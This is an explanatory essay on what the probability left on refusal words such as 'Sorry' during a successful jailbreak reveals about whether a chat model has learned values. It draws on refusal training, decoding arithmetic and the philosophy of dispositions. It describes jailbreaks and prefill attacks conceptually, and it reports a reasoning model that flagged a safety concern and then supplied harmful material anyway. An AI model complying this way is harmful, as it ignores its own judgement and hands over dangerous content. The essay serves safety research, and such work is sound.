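# What residual probability on refusal tokens reveals about whether a model has learned values

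## How a refusal can keep some probability when the model complies

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it picks one. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. This training mostly works, but some inputs, called *jailbreaks*, get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

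Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that openings such as "Sorry" stayed among the more probable first words even when an attack was about to make the model comply. This remaining probability could come from a safety disposition that the attack suppresses, or from a habit of wording. It could also mean very little, since a language model gives some probability to every word in its vocabulary. Which explanation is right matters for judging whether a model that refuses has learned a value or only a way of talking.

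### From text to probabilities

The small pieces, called *tokens*, are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more. "Sorry" may be a single token, while "I'm" usually begins with the token "I".

For every token position in the text, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. The vector starts as a stored code for the token at that position. The model's layers, a few dozen of them in most of the models discussed here, then work on it in order, and each layer adds two updates. The attention update carries in information from earlier positions. The other update comes from a small network called an MLP and depends only on what the vector at that position already holds. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this,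 some details aside, as

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the positions before it), then x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per token, which yields a raw score for each token, its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Writing z_v for the logit of token v,

p(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the context is all the text so far, including the part of the reply that the model has already written. An exponential is never zero, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, whatever training did to it. Only differences between logits count: add 3 to every score and all the probabilities stay where they were. A difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as another, and a difference of 4.5 makes it about 90 times as likely.

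### What refusal training does to the first word

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Given a harmful question, it continues the text in some plausible way, which may be an answer, another question or a forum user's rebuke. A *chat model* is a base model that has been trained further as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of this further training, developers collect pairs of a request and a good reply, then adjust the model so that each token of the reply becomes more probable given the text before it. For requests they want the model to refuse, the good reply is a refusal. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, mixed about 10,000 refusals into general instruction data to train Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. Developers often add preference training, which uses comparisons of better and worse replies.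 Both methods train the model to produce suitable replies, but they don't determine what it computes to produce them.

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. It refused 91 of them and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a dialogue toolkit, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the leading first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

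Chat training strengthens the push toward refusing words. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. For each layer, they measured how much its updates raised refusing words relative to complying words, and how much larger this effect was on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Summed over the layers, the MLP part of this push was larger in the chat version in all 18 pairs. It was also more specific to refusing words. The push toward refusing words was 1.1 times as strong as the push toward matched lists of unrelated words in the base models, and 4.2 times as strong in the chat models.

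Models can also strongly favour one first token when refusing is not at issue. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put an average probability of 0.65 on its most likely first token when answering school mathematics problems. The chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B concentrated its probability on a single opener, while the base version spread it more widely.

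A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters the context, which changes the residual stream and therefore the logits. The attack has worked at the first word when a complying token has the highest logit. A *prefill* is text placed at the start of the model's own reply. The model continues from words that already comply, so it is past the step at which it would have begun a refusal. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an affirmative opening was enough to elicit the rest of a harmful answer. With a prefill, any probability left on refusal therefore has to be measured at the first position the model fills itself.

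In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Weng and colleagues found that the push toward refusal words was weak throughout the reasoning and strong only at the start of the visible answer. A measurement at the first token of the output, where the reasoning begins, would miss it.

### A worked distribution

In an invented example, a jailbreak has worked and the model is about to write the first token of its reply. The vocabulary has only five tokens, to keep the arithmetic simple.

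| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 9 | 8,103 | 84.7% | 58.4% |
| Here | 7 | 1,097 | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| I | 5.5 | 245 | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Sorry | 4.5 | 90 | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| As | 3.5 | 33 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

(The last column comes up under decoding, below.)

A *refusal token* is an ordinary word or word piece that commonly opens a refusal. *Residual refusal probability* is the total probability left on refusal tokens at a step where the model's most likely next token is a compliant one. For a set of refusal tokens R,

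residual refusal probability = Σ_{v in R} p(v | context)

If R contains "Sorry" and "As", the sum is about 1.3%. If the analyst adds "I" to the list, the sum rises to 3.8%, even though the model is the same. Arditi and colleagues defined this sum for a different purpose, which was to estimate quickly, without generating the reply, whether a model would refuse a request. For four of their five model families, all from before 2025, the list was only "I". For the fifth, Qwen, it was "I" and "As".

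The sum also depends on tokens that have nothing to do with refusing. If the logit of "Here" rises from 7 to 9 and the other four logits stay the same, the combined probability of "Sorry" and "As" falls from 1.3% to 0.7%. A fall in residual refusal probability is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anything connected with refusal has weakened.

### Why "I" is ambiguous

Both refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and compliant replies, such as "I'd be glad to" or a first-person story, can start with "I". Some of the probability on that token may therefore come from compliant replies. How much this matters depends on the model and on what people ask it.

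Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, report that in their stored replies from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from a much larger set of replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7% of its other replies. But because there were only 3,713 refusals and 32,967 other replies, about 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. For Qwen3-8B, which refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 replies, the same calculation gives about 60% for replies that began with "I" or "As". A jailbroken model also rarely refuses, so "I" may not indicate refusal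 as reliably there as it does on plain harmful requests.

"As" is also ambiguous. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, it can begin an admission of not knowing something, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats as distinct from a safety refusal. It makes sense to report the sum with and without the ambiguous words, as in the 1.3% and 3.8% above.

### Rank, gap and whole refusals

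Papers on this subject report several quantities that sound like residual refusal probability and behave differently.

One measure is the *rank* of the best refusal token. In the example, "I" ranks third and "Sorry" fourth. Rank gives the order of the tokens but doesn't show how much their probabilities differ. In the mathematics replies that Kim and No measured, the twentieth most likely first token had a mean probability of 0.000013, about 50,000 times smaller than that of the most likely one. A refusal word in the top twenty could therefore have a probability of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

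The *logit gap* compares two lists of openings directly. Foo and Lee compute it from the first-token logits as

G = log Σ_{refusing} exp(z_v) − log Σ_{complying} exp(z_v)

with "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "As" and a few others on the refusing side and "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and the like on the complying side. In the worked example G is −3.2, or −4.3 if "I" belongs to neither list. The gap ignores any token outside the two lists, so an unrelated word that gains probability does not disturb it. As a forecast of the reply it is decent but not perfect. On 180 replies from Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of G agreed with judges' labels 81% of the time. Agreement was 97% where the gap was larger than 3 in either direction, and 70% on replies that the experimenters had obtained by altering the model's internals, where the gaps lay near zero. Arditi and colleagues use a close relative, the log-odds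 of the refusal sum, which puts every token outside the refusal list on the other side.

Then there is the probability of a *whole refusal*. A model's probability for a sequence of tokens is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up such products over a list of stock refusing phrases. The result can differ from the first-token sum. In the invented case, suppose the reply turns out to be a refusal 95% of the time after "Sorry", 60% after "As" and 30% after "I". Refusals with those openings have a total probability of about 1.9%. If 2% of the replies beginning with "Sure" also turn into refusals, they add 1.7 percentage points, more than "Sorry" and "As" together, but measuring refusal tokens at the first step would miss them. Real replies change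 course in both directions. Xu and colleagues found 31 replies out of 250 that began by rejecting a harmful request and then complied.

Measuring the probability of a three-token opening is a compromise between measuring one token and measuring a full reply. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct opens with "I can't", which begins about 88% of that model's refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts. Even so, a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher probability of this opening than a randomly chosen answered prompt only about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

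The first token is an even rougher guide to what the model will write. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet et al., 2024) tested this on Llama-2, an older model, by sampling 100 replies to each of 200 prompts and comparing the number of refusals with the logit of "Sorry" at the first position. Both measures helped distinguish toxic prompts from benign ones, but they correlated only weakly with each other. On multiple-choice questions, where the first token should be most informative, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability differed from Llama-2-7B-chat's written answer in 51.4% of cases.

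Jailbroken replies can also share their first word with the refusals they replace. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs harmful requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. The two replies began with the same word in 10.0% of pairs for a Llama model and 5.5% for Gemma-2. The overlap was rare for most kinds of jailbreak but very common for a few, so an average over attacks can hide those where the first token is useless for telling refusal from compliance.

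### How decoding moves the number

A *decoding rule* is the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it writes "Sure" on every run, and the remaining probability on refusal tokens doesn't affect what the user sees. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one reply in 78 would open with "Sorry" or "As". Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such opening is about 12%.

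Most sampling methods discard unlikely tokens first, because text tends to go wrong at rare tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. If p is 0.95, it keeps only "Sure" and "Here", which together have 96.2%. No reply will start with "I", "Sorry" or "As", even though the model gave them a combined probability of 3.8% before the cutoff.

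*Temperature* pulls the other way. It divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v | context) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

At T = 2, all the differences between logits halve and the distribution flattens. "Sure" falls to 58.4%, while "I", "Sorry" and "As" together rise from 3.8% to about 20%. The residual stream, the logits, the ranks and the logit gap stay the same. The order of operations also matters. If the software applies temperature before top-p, top-p removes only "As" and keeps "I" and "Sorry". A published figure for residual refusal probability is hard to interpret without the temperature and truncation rule, and the safest figure comes from the unmodified distribution at temperature 1.

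The same arithmetic leaves some probability on complying words when a model refuses. Howard and colleagues measured this in seven chat models. At temperature 2, sampling preserved on average 91.9% of the refusals from greedy decoding. When they sampled ten replies per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that did not refuse. Anyone who treats leftover probability on refusal words as a sign of a hidden disposition to refuse needs to explain why leftover probability on complying words is not a sign of a hidden disposition to comply.

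### Ordinary words and trained markers

The phrase "refusal token" has a second meaning in the literature. Jain and colleagues add two new tokens to the model's vocabulary and begin every refusal in the training data with one and every ordinary answer with the other. After training, the model begins each response with one of these tokens. An operator can then set a threshold on the refusal token's probability to make the model refuse more or less often without retraining it.

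A marker of this kind has no other use, and its probability comes from training examples labeled as refusals or answers. The model learns to connect the marker with refusing, but that connection isn't guaranteed, so Jain and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies themselves. A model learns "Sorry" from ordinary text, such as stories and apologies for late replies, before refusal training begins, so the word's probability reflects both that text and the refusal training. The questions here concern ordinary words like "Sorry".

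### Three readings of the remainder

In the *latent-disposition reading*, residual refusal probability comes from a working safety disposition that the attack suppresses. In the *lexical-habit reading*, it comes from a learned tendency to use certain opening words, with little underlying safety disposition. In the *noise reading*, it is only the probability that any distribution leaves on plausible words.

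## What it would mean for a model to have learned a value

The latent-disposition reading assumes that a jailbroken model has a safety disposition that the attack suppresses. Whether it has one depends partly on what "having learned a value" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least five senses. A model can have learned a value in some of these senses but not others, so a finding about refusal tokens may be evidence of learning in one sense and irrelevant to the rest.

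### Five standards

The least demanding standard is *reliable behaviour*, which a model meets if it usually refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, frames alignment in behavioural terms to avoid the dispute over whether models can have moral values. Having such values might require beliefs, desires, intentions or self-awareness, which current models plausibly lack. But a model can behave well for any reason, including that nobody has yet sent it an unusual request.

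*Breadth* requires a disposition to hold across many circumstances. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a hidden, stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with survey data from about 95,000 people. The more advanced models clustered tightly. Most models differed more from their closest-matching country than any two countries differed from each other.

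Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do have values, but their evidence consists largely of survey answers, and part of their case for stability comes from a task that has little to do with values. When two models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to predict emojis, they often settled on the same wrong answer, which the paper treats as a sign of a rigid inner core. A persistent mistake about emojis is stable, but it is hard to see it as something the model values. Models may also not act in line with their survey answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests for this gap by having a model rate which of ten values it should encourage in a given scenario, then write advice to the user, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. The advice is more relevant to refusal than the ratings are.

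*Harm-guided choice* is a causal standard: a model meets it if its internal representation of harm drives what it does. If an experimenter changed only that representation, the reply would change too. No amount of observing the model's behaviour can settle whether it meets this standard.

*Responsiveness to reasons* is the ability to weigh considerations and extend them to cases that training didn't cover. Millière sets four minimum requirements. The model has to detect conflicts between norms even in new contexts, judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand, resolve the conflict by weighing them, and act on the result. Millière argues that preference training generalises only locally, for instance from refusing help with a bomb to refusing help with a missile. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, could fail the last requirement by flagging a safety concern in its written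 reasoning and then supplying the harmful material anyway. The standard is demanding enough that it would also exclude some human conduct, since Millière grants that people who follow moral rules of thumb without deliberating also go wrong in unusual cases.

*Persistence* means that the pattern survives pressure and further training. Millière cites studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning on a few malicious examples, or even on benign ones, brought harmful behaviour back. Zhang and colleagues report almost the opposite, with preferences so fixed that instructions didn't shift them and only changes to the weights would. Both may be right, since the first result concerns refusals and the second concerns opinions. Persistence alone is poor evidence of a value, because a bias or a verbal tic can be just as persistent.

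Residual refusal probability is one number from one context, so it can't establish breadth or persistence. It also can't show reliable behaviour, because it exists only when the model is already about to comply. It might still be a clue that harm guides the model's choices, if the refusal tokens keep some probability because the request is harmful.

### Knowledge, wording and forecasts

Several things other than a value can produce the same refusals, including knowledge that something is harmful. A poisoner and a toxicologist may know the same facts about a poison. A model needs to recognise harmful requests for many ordinary jobs, such as sorting posts for a moderator, and it could do this well even if the recognition had no effect on whether it complied. Evidence that a model recognises harm while complying is therefore, on its own, evidence only of knowledge.

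Learning to imitate human writing may teach a model many sets of values without determining which of them it will act on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values are not separate in language models, because a model learns to imitate human argument, which carries human values with it, so the answers it selects typically have to be both correct and good. This is plausible for much ordinary advice. But human writing also includes instructions for fraud and defences of cruelty, and Millière points out that a base model, trained only to imitate, shows no particular disposition to refuse risky requests.

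A rule about wording links a type of request to a type of opening, such as "I'm sorry". In an ordinary chat, a model with only this rule gives the same replies as a model with the value. But if the task fixes how the reply begins, the model with the value would still withhold the harmful content, in whatever words the format allowed, while the model with only the rule would have nothing to stop it from providing that content.

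A value is hardest to distinguish from an accurate prediction of what an assistant would say. Given a transcript in which a careful assistant receives a harmful request, a base model may well predict a refusal, much as a novelist can write a scrupulous character's lines without sharing the scruples. The prediction depends on the character, so refusal becomes less likely if the transcript describes the assistant as reckless, even though the request is just as harmful.

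A model that only forecasts text would also leave some probability on refusal tokens during a jailbreak. If assistants refuse in 3% of transcripts of that kind, then 3% is the correct forecast. A successful jailbreak is evidence against the idea that training has made the careful assistant the character the model always writes, so that the forecast and the value are now the same thing. For that to be true, the character would have to stay the same when the context suggests a different one.

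### Dispositions, finks and masks

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem using fragile glass. A glass may sit on a shelf for years without breaking and be fragile the whole time. The natural way to explain this is the *simple conditional analysis*:

x is disposed to respond to S with R if and only if, were S to happen to x, x would respond with R.

Suppose S is a harmful request with a jailbreak around it and R is a refusal. On this analysis, a model that complies was not disposed to refuse that input, so there was no disposition for the jailbreak to suppress. The latent-disposition reading can therefore be right only if this analysis is wrong, or at least too simple.

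Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin's example, published in 1994, is the electro-fink, a device attached to a live wire. The wire is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it, but the device detects the touch and makes the wire dead at once, so no current would flow. In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, and if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it tough before it has time to break. A *fink* is anything that, like the device or the sorcerer, removes a disposition as soon as it is tested.

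Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a case in which an object keeps its disposition. A fragile glass cup breaks in stages. A few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way together. A packing company fits a support inside the cup that prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow. The cup is still fragile because the glass itself has not changed, but the packing *masks* its fragility.

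Bird introduced the same idea in 1998 under the name *antidote*. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) explains that a disposition shows itself when its causal basis, the properties of the object that produce the effect, operates in suitable conditions. A fink removes the basis, whereas an antidote leaves it intact and interferes with the conditions. For example, a poison does no harm to someone who has already taken the remedy, though it is still just as toxic.

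The simple analysis can also fail in the other direction. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that isn't fragile but would break if dropped, because an angel who dislikes it would shatter it, *mimicking* fragility.

To apply this to a language model, we have to decide where the causal basis is. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so if the basis is in the weights, it stays intact and the attack resembles packing. If the basis is instead a pattern of activations, such as an internal signal that the request is harmful, the attack may prevent that signal from forming. That would make it closer to a fink, because the basis would be missing when the harmful request arrives. Fine-tuning that strips out refusals removes the disposition permanently.

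Mimics are common in deployed systems. For example, when a separate filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, the model plays no part in the resulting refusals. Lewis describes a similar case in which Willie, a weakling and a pacifist, is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother is disposed to protect him.

A habit of wording is harder to classify, since it is inside the model. Lewis distinguishes fragility from lethality by how the effect has to come about. A thing is fragile only if it would break through a certain direct and standard process, but a virus can be lethal however it kills. HIV is lethal even though the deaths come from other infections that it leaves its victims open to. "Safe" seems to work like "lethal", because any route to a refusal will do. "Has learned to value people's safety" seems to work more like "fragile", because the model has to refuse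 because of the harm. So a stock phrase may make a model safe on some request without the model valuing anything.

### When "masked" explains something and when it excuses

Anyone can protect a claim about dispositions by adding "unless something interferes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports a well-known worry that this makes the claim empty if nothing limits what counts as interference. Calling a glass fragile would then mean only that it would break if struck, unless it didn't, which is also true of a steel bar. "The model values safety, but the attack masks it" can become empty in the same way.

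Bird shows why it doesn't help to list everything that might interfere. Suppose "poisonous" means "kills in the absence of every antidote to any poison". A cobra bites someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic that does nothing against the venom, and the victim dies. The definition can't explain the death, because an antidote was present. Nobody could complete the list of antidotes, either. "This model refuses in the absence of every jailbreak" has both faults. It can't explain why the model sometimes refuses when a jailbreak is present, and nobody can list every jailbreak.

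It also matters whether the mask is internal or external. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, compare two people who drink milk without discomfort. Joon is lactose intolerant but mixes the missing enzyme into the drink. Jim's body produces the enzyme. It makes sense to say that the added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but it would be absurd to say that Jim is also intolerant and that his own enzyme masks it. They conclude that a lasting obstacle inside a thing means the thing doesn't have the disposition. They allow that a temporary obstacle may leave the disposition in place, so someone too drunk to add may still be disposed to add correctly.

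A jailbreak prompt comes from outside the model and is gone when the conversation ends, but it works only because the model is susceptible to it, and that susceptibility is internal and lasts until someone retrains the model. Millière describes a conflict between the model's dispositions to help and to avoid harm, in which the wording of the prompt determines which is stronger. If that is right, Handfield and Bird's argument implies that the model has no general disposition to refuse harmful requests, only a narrower one to refuse them when nothing in the prompt activates a stronger tendency.

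*Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) disputes the argument, holding that anyone who believes in masks and finks should accept internal ones. Lewis thought that one object could have two opposite dispositions at once. But that leaves what Handfield and Bird call the *privileging problem*. If someone who makes slips in arithmetic is disposed both to add correctly and to make those slips, something has to explain why adding correctly is the rule they follow. Similarly, anyone who claims that a model has a masked value has to explain why its tendency to refuse reflects what it values and its tendency to comply is only interference.

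Pointing to a part of the model doesn't fully solve this. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator whose processor can add any two numbers it receives, although the display holds only ten digits. Saying that the processor has the rule for addition and the display gets in the way requires a reason for judging the calculator's dispositions by its processor alone, rather than by the processor and memory together. Researchers who find a component that produces refusals need a similar reason for judging the model's dispositions by that component.

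This dispute is partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who say that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing, and Lewis suspected that the choice might be mere "book-keeping". Everyone agrees that the glass has the molecular structure of any fragile glass, that the packing stops the blow from shattering it, and that it would shatter without the packing.

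Researchers can look for the same kinds of fact in a model. The claim that an attack masks a value is substantive if its defender can identify the basis of the value independently of the refusals, show that this basis is still active during the attack, and show how the attack blocks its effect. Ideally, the defender could also use the claim to predict which new attacks will fail. If the only evidence is that the model refuses at other times, calling the value "masked" adds nothing to the observation that the model sometimes refuses.

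On another account, dispositions are a matter of degree. A thing is disposed to break if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. This suits language models, whose refusal rates are percentages. The difficulty is deciding which cases to count, because a model might refuse 99.9% of the harmful requests that people ordinarily send but none of the ones an attacker selects.

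### Three models with the same 3%

Three hypothetical models each refuse a plain harmful request 95% of the time. Under the same jailbreak, each still puts 3% of its probability on refusal tokens. The jailbreak has lowered each model's log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), from about +2.9 to −3.5.

The *disposition model* still detects the harm, which makes it more likely to refuse, but the attack has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The *habit model* has learned to open with an apology after alarming words, whether or not the request is harmful. In the *noise model*, the attack has disabled whatever produced the refusals, and the remaining 3% is the probability that refusal words would have in any reply of that kind, even a reply to a harmless request.

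Suppose, for simplicity, that the influences on the log-odds add up.

| Influence during the attack | Disposition model | Habit model | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push that depends on harm | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Push from a habit of wording | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Everything else, including the attack | −8.5 | −8.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

The totals are the same, so no measurement of the 3% itself can tell the models apart, but interventions can. The next table gives the probability on refusal tokens after each intervention, with the attack still in place.

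| Intervention | Disposition model | Habit model | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the push that depends on harm | 0.02% | 3% | 3% |
| Delete the habit of wording | 3% | 0.02% | 3% |
| Swap in a harmless request with the same alarming words | 0.02% | 3% | 3% |
| Swap in an equally harmful request in bland words | 3% | 0.02% | 3% |
| Add 3.5 to the logits of all refusal tokens | 50% | 50% | 50% |

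Swapping the request is easier to run as a test because it requires only the model's output probabilities. Deleting components requires access to the model's internals, but it tests the causal claim directly. Raising the logits of the refusal tokens can't serve as a test here because it makes refusal more likely in every model, regardless of what produced the 3%.

Removing the jailbreak doesn't distinguish the models either, because all three go back to refusing 95% of the time. Another test is to start the reply with "Sorry" and let the model continue. The disposition model should then refuse, while the habit model might apologise and then comply. A refusal would be weak evidence of a value, because any competent language model has learned that such an opening usually leads to a refusal in ordinary text. An apology followed by a full harmful answer would be stronger evidence that the model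 hasn't learned the value.

In a real model, the 3% would probably come from a mix of these sources, perhaps one percentage point from each. Later layers may also compensate when an experimenter deletes a component, so probability that remains after the deletion could still have depended on that component.

The noise model may still have a value. Its refusals of plain requests could come from a mechanism that responds to harm but that the attack prevents from starting, much as the sorcerer's spell removes the glass's fragility. The noise reading concerns only the residual refusal probability under attack, so it leaves open why the model refuses when nobody attacks it. The disposition model meets only the standard of harm-guided choice. Nothing in the table shows that it would respond to reasons or that its pattern would survive retraining.

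### Whether a value that gives way is still a value

The disposition model complied in the end, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it has a value. The argument that it does is that a value can be weak and still exist. Bird describes an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin and bites his tongue when provoked, but is irascible throughout. When people's kindness gives way to exhaustion, drink or pressure, we don't usually conclude that they were never kind. A weak value can also explain why the model refuses plain requests and why some attacks fail.

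The case for saying no is that values matter mainly when something competes with them. Refusing is easy when nothing in the prompt encourages compliance. On this view, a commitment that fails when a request is reworded is closer to a default setting than to a value. Millière's contrast between people and models supports this side. People can also be manipulated, but they can notice that two norms conflict and think about which should take priority, which generally makes them harder to exploit. The comparison with drunkenness is doubtful too, because a drunk person sobers up, while the same jailbreak keeps working until someone retrains the model. A defender could answer that the jailbreak's effect is also temporary, since it ends with the conversation.

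One way to test the disagreement is to vary the severity of the harm. If a model values people's safety, it should resist more as the potential harm grows. An attack that gets help with a petty fraud should fail more often on a request that could kill thousands. Even when the model complies with both, the harm-dependent push toward refusal should be larger for the more harmful request. If refusal were only a default setting, it would give way equally in both cases. But developers may have trained harder on the gravest topics, so the difference would have to appear for kinds of harm that the refusal training didn't cover.

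## How much of the remainder is noise

Softmax gives every token some probability, so refusal words have a little in every reply a model writes, even one about growing tomatoes. Training on ordinary text adds more. A nonzero residual refusal probability is therefore no evidence of a safety disposition. To learn anything from it, a researcher has to know how large it would have been if the request's harmfulness had made no difference.

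### What smoothing can account for

During training, a model pays a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model does better if it keeps a little probability even on words it has never seen in a given context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

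p(v | context) = λ · p*(v | context) + (1 − λ) · q(v | context)

Here p* is the true distribution of next words in human text, q is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and λ is close to 1. Suppose λ never falls below some minimum λ_min, and q never gives a word more than (1 + δ) times its equal share. Then a word that could not come next in real text has a probability of at most

(1 + δ)(1 − λ_min) / V

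where V is the size of the vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues offer 0.8 as an example of λ_min. With δ at 0.5 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 2.3 millionths per word, or 0.0023% for a list of ten refusal words. The 1.3% in the earlier worked distribution is more than 500 times that.

The bound depends on q being nearly uniform, and *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that it isn't. In a plot of the logits of Llama-3 8B's chat version on a mathematics question, most of the vocabulary formed a bell curve, with a few tokens far above it. Softmax turns a bell curve of logits into a distribution with a long upper tail, so some irrelevant words get far more than an equal share of the probability. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a value the paper treats as typical, a token three standard deviations above the mean is about 300 times as likely as one at the mean.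 But the top token was about ten standard deviations above the mean. At that distance, the token at three standard deviations would have less than two millionths of the top token's probability, and the whole bell curve would have about 0.4% of the top token's probability, so a "Sorry" at 1% isn't part of that background.

Probability can also end up on the wrong words because a model computes a hundred thousand or more logits from a vector of only a few thousand numbers. It can't set them all independently, so raising one word's logit may raise others too. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) shows that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, gives some implausible continuations of "Taylor" more probability than plausible ones. It also proves that if a model underestimates no token's log-probability by more than δ, it overestimates no token's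 probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). This bound guarantees that a 3% remainder reflects a word that really could come next only if the model puts no token more than about 3% below its true probability, which would be very hard to check.

Passing this test would show only that "Sorry" is a plausible way to begin a response. Its probability could still be noise in a more serious sense. Attack prompts are often long and strange, and a model might put 1% on "Sorry" after any such prompt, whatever the request.

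### Flatter distributions and common words

An attack may also raise the probability of refusal words simply by making the model less certain. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token usually had one or two likely candidates after harmless prompts and more after attacked prompts. Raising the temperature similarly spreads probability across more tokens.

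This flattening doesn't happen in every model. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether low confidence in the first token can be used to detect jailbreaks. They measured this by *AUC*, the probability that a model is less confident on a randomly chosen jailbreak than on a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is no better than guessing). For one automated attack, the AUC was 0.887 on Llama-2-7B but 0.047 on Vicuna-13B, both models from 2023, which means Vicuna was nearly always more confident on the jailbreak than on the harmless prompt.

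Uncertainty also doesn't raise the probability of all words equally. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines the last layers of several older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. Some neurons in these layers make the whole distribution flatter or sharper while barely changing the order of the words. Others move the distribution towards or away from the overall frequency of words in text, which is roughly what a model predicts when it has little other information. "I" is one of the most common words in English, so a shift towards overall frequency should raise its probability more than that of "Sorry".

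### Three comparisons

The most important comparison puts a harmless request inside the same attack text, or *wrapper*, as the harmful one. If refusal words get 3% of the probability with either request, the wrapper accounts for the 3%. The harmless request should resemble the harmful one as closely as possible. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote their harmless requests by hand for *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, keeping the topic, grammatical form and type of output and removing only the harmful goal. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes putting both requests of each pair into identical wrappers drawn from 257 templates and four encodings, so the result doesn't depend on any one template.

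Tools that read a model's activations need the same precaution. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a detector to use activations to identify harmful prompts. Their training data included both harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreak templates, so that the detector couldn't learn to respond to the template.

A second comparison uses unrelated words that are about as common as the refusal words. For refusal tokens R and control words C, define

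r = log Σ_{v in R} p(v | context) − log Σ_{v in C} p(v | context)

If refusal words and control words both rise from 1% to 3%, r does not change, and the rise has nothing to do with refusing. As with the logit gap, changes elsewhere in the vocabulary cancel out. The control words should initially be about as probable as the refusal words, because flattening the distribution moves every ratio towards 1. The quantity to report is r for the wrapped harmful request minus r for the wrapped harmless one.

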